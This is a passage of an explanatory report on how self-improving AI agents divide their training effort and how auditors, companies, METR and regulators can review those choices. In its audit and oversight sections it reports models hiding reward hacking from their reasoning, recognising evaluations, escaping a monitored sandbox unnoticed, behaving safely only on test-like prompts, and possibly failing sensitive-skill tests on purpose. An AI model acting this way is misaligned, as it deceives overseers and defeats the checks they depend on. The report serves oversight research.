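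More importantly, the formula doesn't include the agent's competence or its users' needs, so a low number could mean lock-in or sensible specialisation. An unplanned fall from 2.6 to 1.5 is a good reason to run the restart test.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Minimum shares

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for every skill. If the allocator would give skill $i$ the share $q_i$, a reserve $r$ divided equally among $n$ skills changes this to

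$$s_i=\frac{r}{n}+(1-r)\,q_i.$$

Reserving 20% of effort and splitting it evenly across ten skills guarantees each skill 2%, whatever the allocator prefers. Even if the allocator puts the remaining 80% into one skill, that skill gets 82% and the other nine get 2% each, which amounts to about 2.4 effective skills.

If the favourite skill was the only one worth practising, the agent wastes 18% of its budget. With the learning curve $1-e^{-0.1x}$ and 20 units of effort, it reaches 80.6% on that skill instead of 86.5%. With 100 units, the loss is negligible because the curve is nearly flat by then.

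The guaranteed practice time may also be too short to be useful. In a week of continuous practice, a 20% reserve is about 34 hours. Split evenly, that gives ten skills 3.4 hours each, or fifty skills 40 minutes each. If skills are slow to improve at first, it may be better to give the whole reserve to one skill at a time. Each of ten skills would then get 34 hours once every ten weeks.

#### Probes of neglected skills

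The agent can also adapt the Vietnamese test used by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues. It can train a copy of itself on a neglected skill, see how fast the copy learns, and discard it if the result is disappointing. This tests the skill without harming the others. But the probes in that study used one eighth as many tokens as the main training, which is a lot of training for a single neglected language. A short probe would also miss the late gains in web research.

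Sampling a few dozen attempts at each neglected task takes less effort. If the agent sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning can reinforce those successes. If it never does, Qu's results suggest giving it worked examples before reinforcement learning. The agent should sample its training tasks as well as its test tasks, or it could wrongly dismiss a skill like the one Gemma learned.

#### Archives of varied agents

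An agent can also keep an archive of varied versions of itself. Without one, Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents made little progress outside coding. The drawback is that the agent spends some attempts developing versions that currently perform worse.

An agent that trains its weights can use its original model in a similar way. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* proposes holding the model close to its original behaviour on problems it rarely solves, while training normally on the rest. In a study of 3,000 problems, this preserved rare correct solutions that ordinary training lost. The agent first has to identify the problems it rarely solves, which takes many attempts per problem.

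#### Novelty rewards

Rewarding new behaviour discourages repetition, but new behaviour is often useless. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, a network that only imitated its own successful attempts tried many new shortcuts, but most were invalid. Reinforcement learning did better because it compared successes with failures on the same problem and kept mainly the valid shortcuts. A bonus for novelty alone would have rewarded valid and invalid shortcuts alike. The agent should receive the bonus only when the new method works or the new task teaches it something, so novelty rewards depend on the same graders whose gaps helped lock the agent into narrow skills.

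#### Resets

Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity by resetting a network's least-used units to random starting values, a method they call continual backpropagation. They reset only about one unit per 200 updates in a layer of 512. When networks learned to recognize 100 kinds of image, five at a time, one trained the ordinary way ended 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch, while the one with resets showed no loss of plasticity.

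A penalty on large weights also helps, but in the robot experiment it kept the weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list several such methods for language models but leave open whether they would work. Resetting a scaffold is much easier. The agent can occasionally attempt a task with an empty library and its original instructions to see whether it does better.

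### When narrowness is the right choice

An agent should specialise if only its best skill counts, as when it enters a single contest.

Working in a team is another good reason to specialize. Suppose four agents each have 20 units of effort, and four equally important skills all follow the curve $1-e^{-0.1x}$. If every agent spreads its effort evenly, each succeeds at 39% of tasks in every skill. If each agent takes a different skill, it succeeds at 86% of tasks in that skill, and the team succeeds at 86% overall, provided it sends each task to the right agent. If one specialist breaks down and all its tasks fail, the team still completes 65% of requests. The team's effective number of skills is 4, although each specialist's is 1.

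Four specialists do less well when most requests suddenly concern one skill, because three of them have little to do. They also have to pass work to one another when a task needs several skills. The bigger risk is that the agents don't divide the skills at all. If four copies of the same model use the same progress measurements to decide what to practise, they may all choose coding because it has the best grader. The restart test should then apply to the whole team's budget, since each agent could justify its own choice even if none of them practises web research.

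## Checking an agent's allocation choices from records and tests

The restart test requires knowing what the agent believed about its learning curves when it made each choice, and its final scores don't contain that information. An auditor (a person or team that checks the agent's choices) has to find out whether the agent followed the objective people gave it, whether its progress estimates were accurate, and whether it built capabilities nobody asked for.

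An agent's estimates of its own success and the decisions it bases on them need separate checks, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of contracts for coding tasks that paid $1 for success and took away $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. An auditor who saw only the poor profits might have concluded that the models were ignoring the objective.

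### Why many goals could favour self-improvement

The worry about unrequested capabilities comes partly from an argument that self-improvement helps with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent spends resources on an improvement once but benefits from it in everything it does afterwards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), listing cognitive enhancement, self-preservation and acquiring resources among the subgoals that suit many different final goals. If they are right, a coding agent and a poetry-writing agent might both begin by building better tools and looking for more computing power.

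One objection is that an improvement can be useful without justifying the resources it takes. Bostrom accepted that an agent may prefer less knowledge if acquiring it takes a lot of resources, or if the agent can rely on expert advice. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow went further in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow modelled agents with randomly selected desires and found that rationality biases them towards keeping their desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but found no general bias towards self-improvement. People don't select an AI system's goals at random, however, so this result weakens the general argument without showing how any particular agent will behave.

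An auditor can ask how much self-improvement the objective justifies. In the earlier example, where $m$ days of investment multiply learning speed by $\sqrt{1+m}$, an agent with five days should invest one of them, which brings it to 43% competence. If it invests three, it reaches only 33%. Three days would be the best investment for an agent with eleven days, so a five-day agent that invests three has either miscalculated or planned for six more days than it has. To tell which, the auditor needs to know how many days the agent was planning for.

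### The allocation record

An *allocation record* is a log of what the allocator chose, what it passed over, what it expected to gain and what it gained for each decision. The training software should lock the forecasts and shares before practice starts, so that nobody can change them to match the results. It should also enter the resources used and the measured gains itself.

The example below comes from the fourth day of the invented week, after one day of practice on each skill. Coding makes up 80% of users' requests, and tests use 800 tasks per skill. The ± figures are about two standard errors.

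| Field | What it contains | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Weights and planning period in force | Coding 80%, mathematics 10%, web research 10%; seven days |
| Options | Everything the agent considered, including what it rejected | A day of coding, mathematics or web research |
| Forecast gain | Expected gain from each option | Coding +3, mathematics +10, web research +2 points; each ±5 |
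| Cost | Computing, money and human time for each option | 24 hours, about $540, no human time |
| Share | Part of the budget each option receives | Mathematics 100%, others 0% |
| Stated reason | The agent's own explanation | "Mathematics has the largest expected gain." |
| Measured gain | Change in the practised skill | Mathematics +6 points, ±5 |
| Effects on other skills | Change in every other skill | Coding 0, web research −1 point; each ±4 |
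| Saved state | What someone needs to repeat the decision | Copies of the agent and allocator, their inputs and the random seed |

This entry already shows a mistake. Weighted by users' requests, the forecast gains are 2.4 points for coding, 1.0 for mathematics and 0.2 for web research, so the agent should have spent the day on coding. The stated reason is true of the raw gains but leaves out the weights.

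The entry is less informative about the other two matters. The forecast for mathematics was 4 points too high, which is within the margin of error, and the agent may have improved at something that isn't on the list.

The full record is a proposal, but some systems already keep parts of it. Zhang and colleagues store every hyperagent with its test results, and Gaven and colleagues store recent attempts and old versions of the *MAGELLAN* predictor. These records are kept to guide later choices, not for auditors. The part of a hyperagent that rewrites its code can read the archive and the number of rounds remaining, so it could also learn from the archive what its evaluators measure. Auditors should keep their own copy where the agent can't read or edit it.

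### Five tests

An auditor can test the record in five ways. Researchers have tried something similar to each, but using them to audit a self-directed agent's allocator is still a proposal.

| Test | What researchers have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compare forecasts with results | Comparing models' predicted and actual success on tasks | Tracking an allocator's forecast errors over many decisions |
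| Change one input and rerun | Changing facts or hints in a language model's prompt | Replaying allocation decisions from saved states |
| Measure competence on unseen tasks | Held-out tasks and private grades | Tasks that an auditor chooses after practice ends |
| Test skills that received no budget | Testing new models for dangerous capabilities | Comparing those scores with the allocation record |
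| Compare shares with a simple rule | Comparing allocators with random or equal practice in experiments | Watching a working agent's departures from the rule |

#### Forecasts and results

The auditor subtracts the measured gain from the forecast in each entry and averages the differences. In the example, a single measured gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Over 25 independent entries, the average would have a standard error of 0.5 points, so a habit of overestimating by 2 points would be easy to see.

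If an auditor checked forecasts only for the skills the agent chose, they would look too high even if the agent were an unbiased forecaster. Suppose that practice on either of two skills would add 5 points, and that the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The agent picks the skill with the higher forecast, which averages 6.4 points, so it appears to overestimate by 1.4 points. The auditor can avoid this by using choices the agent made at random. *MAGELLAN* makes at least a fifth of its choices this way.

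Language models' forecasts of their own success tend to be too high. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested was overconfident about coding tasks, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two test sets. Qwen3.5-9B, the worst-calibrated, overestimated its rate by 41 points on the harder set.

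If an agent overestimates its current and future success rates by the same amount, the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other to forecast its gain. A growing overestimate doesn't cancel. All the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested on long software tasks became more overconfident as they worked. If an agent's confidence grows with practice in the same way, it will see progress that hasn't happened. The auditor should also check the errors for each skill separately, because if only the coding forecasts are too high, the agent may be spending too much of its budget on coding.

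#### Reruns with one input changed

With a saved state, the auditor can rerun a decision with one thing changed. In the example, the agent chose mathematics although 80% of requests concerned coding. The auditor could restore the allocator's saved state from that morning and raise the weight on coding to 95%, then lower it to 10%. If the allocator chooses mathematics every time, it probably isn't using the weights.

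*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar test for language models. The test changes the factors in the prompt that a model named as decisive in its reasoning, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

A language model may answer differently each time, so the auditor has to compare many reruns. If the model chooses mathematics in 60% of reruns with one prompt and 50% with the other prompt, the auditor needs about 200 reruns of each before that difference equals two standard errors. Doing these reruns is still far quicker than repeating the practice.

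#### Competence on unseen tasks

An agent's own tests can exaggerate its gains, as they did in AIDE². An auditor can choose new tasks after practice ends, so that neither the agent nor its task generator can prepare for them. To get a starting score, the auditor can give the same tasks to the copy of the agent saved before practice.

Suppose the agent gains 6 points on its own tests and 1 point on the auditor's. If each of the four scores comes from a separate set of tasks, each set needs about 1,600 tasks for the 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. Testing both versions of the agent on the same tasks reduces that number.

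#### Sensitive skills that received no budget

Some skills, such as finding security flaws or manipulating people, could do harm if they grew unnoticed. Such a skill may improve even when an agent's records show 0% of its effort going to it. Coding practice may make the agent better at finding security flaws, and the agent could also record security practice as coding.

The auditor should therefore test sensitive skills before training and at regular intervals, regardless of the shares in the record. Developers already run such tests on new models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical and biological risks.

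If the security score rises, the auditor still has to find out why. The auditor can train a saved copy of the agent for the same length of time on randomly chosen coding tasks. If the copy improves just as much at finding flaws, the rise is probably a side effect of coding practice. If it improves much less, the auditor should look closely at the tasks the agent chose. This test means doing the training twice, so it makes sense only for large or worrying increases.

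#### A simple reference rule

The last test compares the agent's shares with those of a fixed rule that anyone can calculate. One such rule gives each skill a share in proportion to its weight times its latest measured gain, divided by its cost. If $s_i$ is the actual share of skill $i$ and $r_i$ is its share under the rule, the part of the budget that would have to move is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i-r_i|.$$

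In the example, the rule gives 67% to coding, 28% to mathematics and 6% to web research. The agent gave everything to mathematics, so $D$ is 72%.

A large $D$ is a reason to ask the agent for an explanation, but it may have a good one. For example, the rule allocates very little effort to web research because the gains come late, and a better-informed agent would allocate more. If the agent departs from the rule for months, always in favour of the same skill and without better results, its explanation becomes harder to believe. The auditor can also check whether the agent's effective number of skills falls over the same period.

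### What an auditor can see in each kind of allocator

| Allocator | What the auditor can inspect | What is hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with explicit scores | Every average, count and formula | Whether the payoff measures useful learning |
| Learned predictor | Its forecast for any task, its past versions and its training data | Why it treats two tasks as similar |
| Language model that chooses in words | Its instructions, its stated reason and its choices in reruns | Whether the stated reason caused the choice |

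A bandit is the easiest allocation method to check, because the auditor can recalculate each skill's share from the recorded averages. If the agent used different shares, the program didn't follow its rule. But a match doesn't show that the rule was good, or that a payoff such as absolute advantage measures useful learning.

The auditor can get a learned predictor's forecasts for thousands of tasks and measure the agent's success on a sample of them. The auditor can also change one word of a task description to see what the forecast responds to. *MAGELLAN* calculates its forecast from the language model's internal representation of the task, which changes during training. Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they froze the language model, so a designer can't simply freeze it to make the predictor easier to audit. The record has to include a copy of the predictor as it was at each decision,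 since the current version may give a different forecast.

Auditors have the most to read when a language model allocates effort by reasoning in words. Its explanation may include users' needs, slow starts and earlier failures, none of which appear in a bandit's averages. An agent may also combine the methods, using a language model to list the skills and a bandit to set the shares. An auditor can then use the bandit's formulas to explain the shares, but not why those skills are on the list.

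### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an explanation is *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. An explanation can be sensible and persuasive without being faithful.

To test whether a model's explanations are complete, researchers often add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model never mentions it, the explanation has left out a cause. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An allocator could likewise respond to something in its prompt, such as which skill is listed first, and give a different reason for its choice.

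*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 models with downloadable weights in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size. It also cites a finding that reinforcement learning with checked answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. Self-directed agents often train this way, so their explanations could become less reliable as their scores improve.

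The experiment closest to an allocation decision is more encouraging. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models random preferences about 100 kinds of choice. For example, a model choosing between flats might learn to give high ceilings a lot of weight and floor space very little. The examples the models learned from showed choices but never the weights behind them. The researchers then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and separately asked the models what weights they used.

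The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other. Versions without the training on preferences did little better than guessing, so the two models were not just reporting common sense. When the researchers trained the two models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for other kinds of choice rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Even then, the stated weights accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the actual ones.

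An auditor could use the same method on an allocator. A few hundred choices between pairs of skills would show how much weight the allocator gives to forecast gains, required effort and users' requests, and the auditor could compare those weights with the ones the allocator reports. Plunkett and colleagues used models that are old by 2026 standards and preferences they had created for the experiment, so the correlations may differ for a working agent.

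Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, but also research showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need written reasoning to divide a budget among fifty skills, but not to choose one of three.

Models can also do more reasoning than before without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on mathematics problems that they had to solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over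 tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

#### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make a model hide its reasons even when nobody intends it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often.

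A model trained with a penalty that took its reasoning into account kept reward hacking but mentioned it less often. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty ignored the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

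The same thing could happen to the "stated reason" field. Suppose an auditor finds the reason "coding has the easiest grader to satisfy" and the developers train the agent not to write this. The agent may keep choosing coding for that reason but write that users need it. Developers should fix the grader and leave the written reason out of the reward.

### Tests that an agent can recognise or influence

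An agent that knows it is taking a test may behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that notices a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but an agent could deliberately fail a test of a sensitive skill, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the skill hadn't grown.

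For ordinary skills, the auditor can reduce this problem by taking test tasks from real requests and mixing them into the agent's normal work. This is harder for sensitive skills, since few users ask for them. The auditor could instead give a copy of the agent a little practice in the skill. If the copy's score rises much faster than an earlier version's did, the agent may have been hiding some of its ability. It may also have become a faster learner, so the result is a reason for suspicion but not proof.

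*Loss of Oversight*, a report based on interviews with 25 experts and summarised by Taylor (2026), concludes that monitoring an agent's actions provides a minimum level of oversight but is also insufficient on its own. 凤凰网科技 reports on a simulation in which models tried to escape from a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs but escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models escaped unnoticed in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

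An auditor of allocation choices has an easier job than that monitor because the auditor has time to repeat a measurement after the decision. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI judges that existing oversight techniques largely work for today's systems, but warns that they depend on properties, such as reasoning in readable text, that may not last.

Agents can also influence the measurements. An agent that earns credit for accurate forecasts can predict a small gain and stop practising once it achieves that gain, and an agent that writes its own tests can make them easy. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that models find more of these reward-raising shortcuts as they become more capable, even while their real skills improve. In one experiment, models learned to behave safely on prompts that looked like tests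 and unsafely on others.

The best protection is to keep the measurements outside the agent's control, as in the main hyperagent experiments. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting agents change the procedure that selects which agents to build on, which would leave an auditor with one fewer fixed reference.

### Records too long to read

An agent that reconsiders how it divides its effort every ten minutes makes 1,008 decisions in a week. One person would need 84 hours to read them all at five minutes each. Successes need reading as well as failures, because an agent may have cut corners or lost track of important information even when it appears to have succeeded, as Data & Society (2026) warns in a guide to human oversight of agents.

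Random sampling works well for common faults but often misses rare ones. A sample of 50 entries has a 92% chance of including at least one with a given fault if 5% of entries contain it, but only a 5% chance if just one of the 1,008 entries does. The auditor should therefore always read the entries that moved the most money, departed furthest from the reference rule or involved a sensitive skill, and sample the rest at random. The agent shouldn't know in advance which entries the auditor will read.

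Summaries save more time but can leave out an important entry. An ordinary program can calculate the total budget for each skill, the average forecast error and the largest departures from the reference rule. A summary written by the agent has the same weakness as the agent's stated reasons. Another language model could write the summary instead, much as developers already use one AI system to monitor another. The auditor could then check the summary against a few full entries.

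People can also review only large changes. The agent then adjusts its shares freely within a set range and needs approval to go beyond it. Companies commonly set approval limits for spending, but applying them to an agent's practice shares is a proposal, as are the sampling and summary schemes described here.

Whether the limit works depends on which earlier share the current one is compared with. Suppose the agent needs approval to move any skill's share by more than 10 points, and it adds 2 points a day to coding. If each day's share is compared with the previous day's, the agent can add 60 points in a month without asking. If it is compared with the last approved share, the agent has to ask on the sixth day.

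A limit on shares alone also doesn't catch growth in the total budget. If the budget doubles, a skill that keeps its 30% share gets twice as much practice, so the rule needs a second limit in hours or money. The agent should need approval before spending any time on new or sensitive skills, and company policy or law may require approval for other changes too.

If the limit is too tight, an allocator that reacts to noise would ask for approval constantly, and the people in charge would soon stop reading the requests. In the earlier softmax example, one bad batch cut the share for mathematics from 67% to 31%. Applying the limit to weekly averages would filter out most of this noise. While a request is pending, the agent can continue with the last approved shares, so a slow answer wastes little computing time.

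Developers could choose the limit by applying several candidates to old allocation records and counting the requests each would have produced. If a 5-point limit would have produced forty requests a week and a 10-point limit only three, they could check whether those three included the changes they most wanted to see. The limit will need adjusting as the agent improves. Liu and van der Schaar call for oversight that evolves with an agent's capabilities. If the agent has become a faster learner, an hour of practice may change it far more than it changed the version the limit was set for.

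## Who reviews self-improvement now, and what they can see

In late 2026, the companies building self-improving AI did most of the review themselves, under rules they had written. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, checked some of the companies' claims. Nearly all of this work concerned how capable a model was or how fast capabilities were growing, and very little examined what an agent had chosen to improve.

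Agents already influence some of those choices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) judges that the leading companies are close to handing over all the work of carrying out AI research, including generating and filtering training data and supplying the reward signal in later training. People still set the priorities, but an agent that filters the data affects which skills the next model practises.

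### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. To meet it, capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. AI's own research work, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

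Anthropic applies this test to itself, and its public and private accounts have differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

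METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen its unredacted findings, thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so whoever applies a sharp threshold must rely heavily on judgement.

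The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold at a model that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" threshold is full automation of AI research. One sign would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The High threshold calls for stronger security. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that can do the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost. Both levels call for tighter protection of the model's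 weights, and Google itself judges whether a model has reached them.

These thresholds all measure how much research AI can do or how much it speeds up progress. An agent could stay below every one of them while spending its whole budget on learning to find security flaws. The companies also test for such dangerous skills, but those tests can only detect a skill once the agent has it, and can't show that the agent set out to acquire it.

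### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside review is the METR assessment of November 5, 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR, which accepts no payment for such work. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and points to METR's close ties to the industry and to Anthropic's upcoming stock-market launch, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR itself disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

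Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that they held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes metrics on several stages of training, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

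METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

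Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be roughly 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

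Salvaggio objects that benchmarks measure tasks with answers a computer can check, the same tasks that reinforcement learning trains models to do well. Faster progress on those tasks doesn't mean that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. He cites a study in which agents attempted research questions from unpublished papers and kept following approaches that had plainly failed, much as Lim and colleagues' agents kept their strategies. This is a good argument against reading the estimate as a measure of general research ability. It is weaker against METR's own claim, which covers only well-specified tasks.

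#### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Bot Mutiny says METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Outsiders have to fill the gap with models of their own. Cotra, for instance, tries to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Overall capability depends on the amount of training compute and on how efficiently the algorithms use it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the acceleration itself is uncertain. Finding more efficient algorithms takes both labour and computing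 for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery $R$ depends on labour $L$ and experiment compute $C$ as

$$R \propto \sqrt{L\,C}.$$

If $C$ stays the same, a rate 2 to 3 times as high requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because each new discovery takes more work than the last, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

The equal split between labour and compute is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, the same calculation would give 8 to 27 before any correction. Anthropic's figures on bottlenecks might narrow that range, but they are redacted.

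#### A check that Anthropic dropped

In METR's data, training compute in each domain comes closest to the shares in an allocation record, the log described in the previous section. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have covered the company's overall allocation, without separating people's decisions from agents' decisions.

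### Reviews of single models and reports

METR's shorter reviews rely more on what the company supplies. In September, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. The main evidence was the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten working days of access to the model, during which it ran a few tests of its own and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

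Scores on 212 benchmarks can show that a model has improved at a skill nobody mentioned, such as finding security flaws, but not whether it practised that skill or improved as a side effect.

An earlier review shows that outsiders can find errors in a company's argument when they see the evidence behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, partly based on a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report still relied substantially on non-public evidence.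 METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

OpenAI has a system that monitors what its internal agents do. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing it. According to Bot Mutiny, they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed in July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. A monitor like this could in principle log allocation decisions too, but it is designed to catch harmful actions, and moving another day of training to coding doesn't look harmful.

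METR does much of the outside review. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If companies stopped giving it access, little outside review would remain. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

### Law and proposed bans

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and provide it to the AI Office on request, so officials don't have to rely on developers to volunteer it. The documentation covers training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, and the computing used. If an agent had divided up the training, a description of how it did so would arguably belong there. But a developer can meet this requirement with a general description of the method, without a log of individual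 decisions.

The duty also applies to models that developers put on the market. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that rules tied to public release miss the risks of automated research, because companies use new models internally first. Some recent incidents involved models the public never had access to. A self-directed agent could spend months improving itself inside a company before such a rule applied.

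Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged American companies to police themselves. Proposals in the United States in autumn 2026 would instead ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

The case for a ban is that capabilities could improve faster than anyone's ability to oversee them, in which case review after the fact would come too late. Many people in the industry share this worry. The newsletter The Attack Surface reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, but supporting the ability to slow down is much weaker than supporting a ban.

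But a ban would mean losing benefits. Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to do enormous good in science and healthcare, though it also warns that such systems may increase the risk of losing control. Critics like Salvaggio doubt that current evidence points to runaway improvement.

A ban on AI-driven self-improvement would also have to define what counts as such, a question Lorica (2026) raises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A law against any use of AI in AI research would forbid coding assistants, while a law against full automation would miss an agent that plans all the training and has a person approve it each morning. To tell that arrangement from real human control, a regulator would need to know how often the person changed the plan, which an allocation record could show.

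### What outsiders could get today

Outside information about self-improvement work is scarce. In *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, Perrigo (2026) presented one October report as "a rare look" at it. The table compares the parts of an allocation record with the nearest equivalents that the public and METR have seen at Anthropic. Those equivalents mostly describe the company's decisions, because no published account shows an agent there setting its own training budget.

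| Part of the record | Public | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Options rejected | None published | None described |
| Forecast gains | Redacted | Forecasts for a future model |
| Shares and costs | Only that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration | Training compute in each domain |
| Stated reasons | Company statements | About fifteen staff interviews |
| Measured gains | Benchmark scores, mostly for released models | Scores for internal models as well |
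| Saved state | None | Ten working days' access to Mythos 5.1, but no copy of it |

Outsiders can therefore see gains much more easily than choices. Without the rejected options and a saved state, they can't rerun a decision or run the restart test for lock-in. Lorica notes that METR also did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

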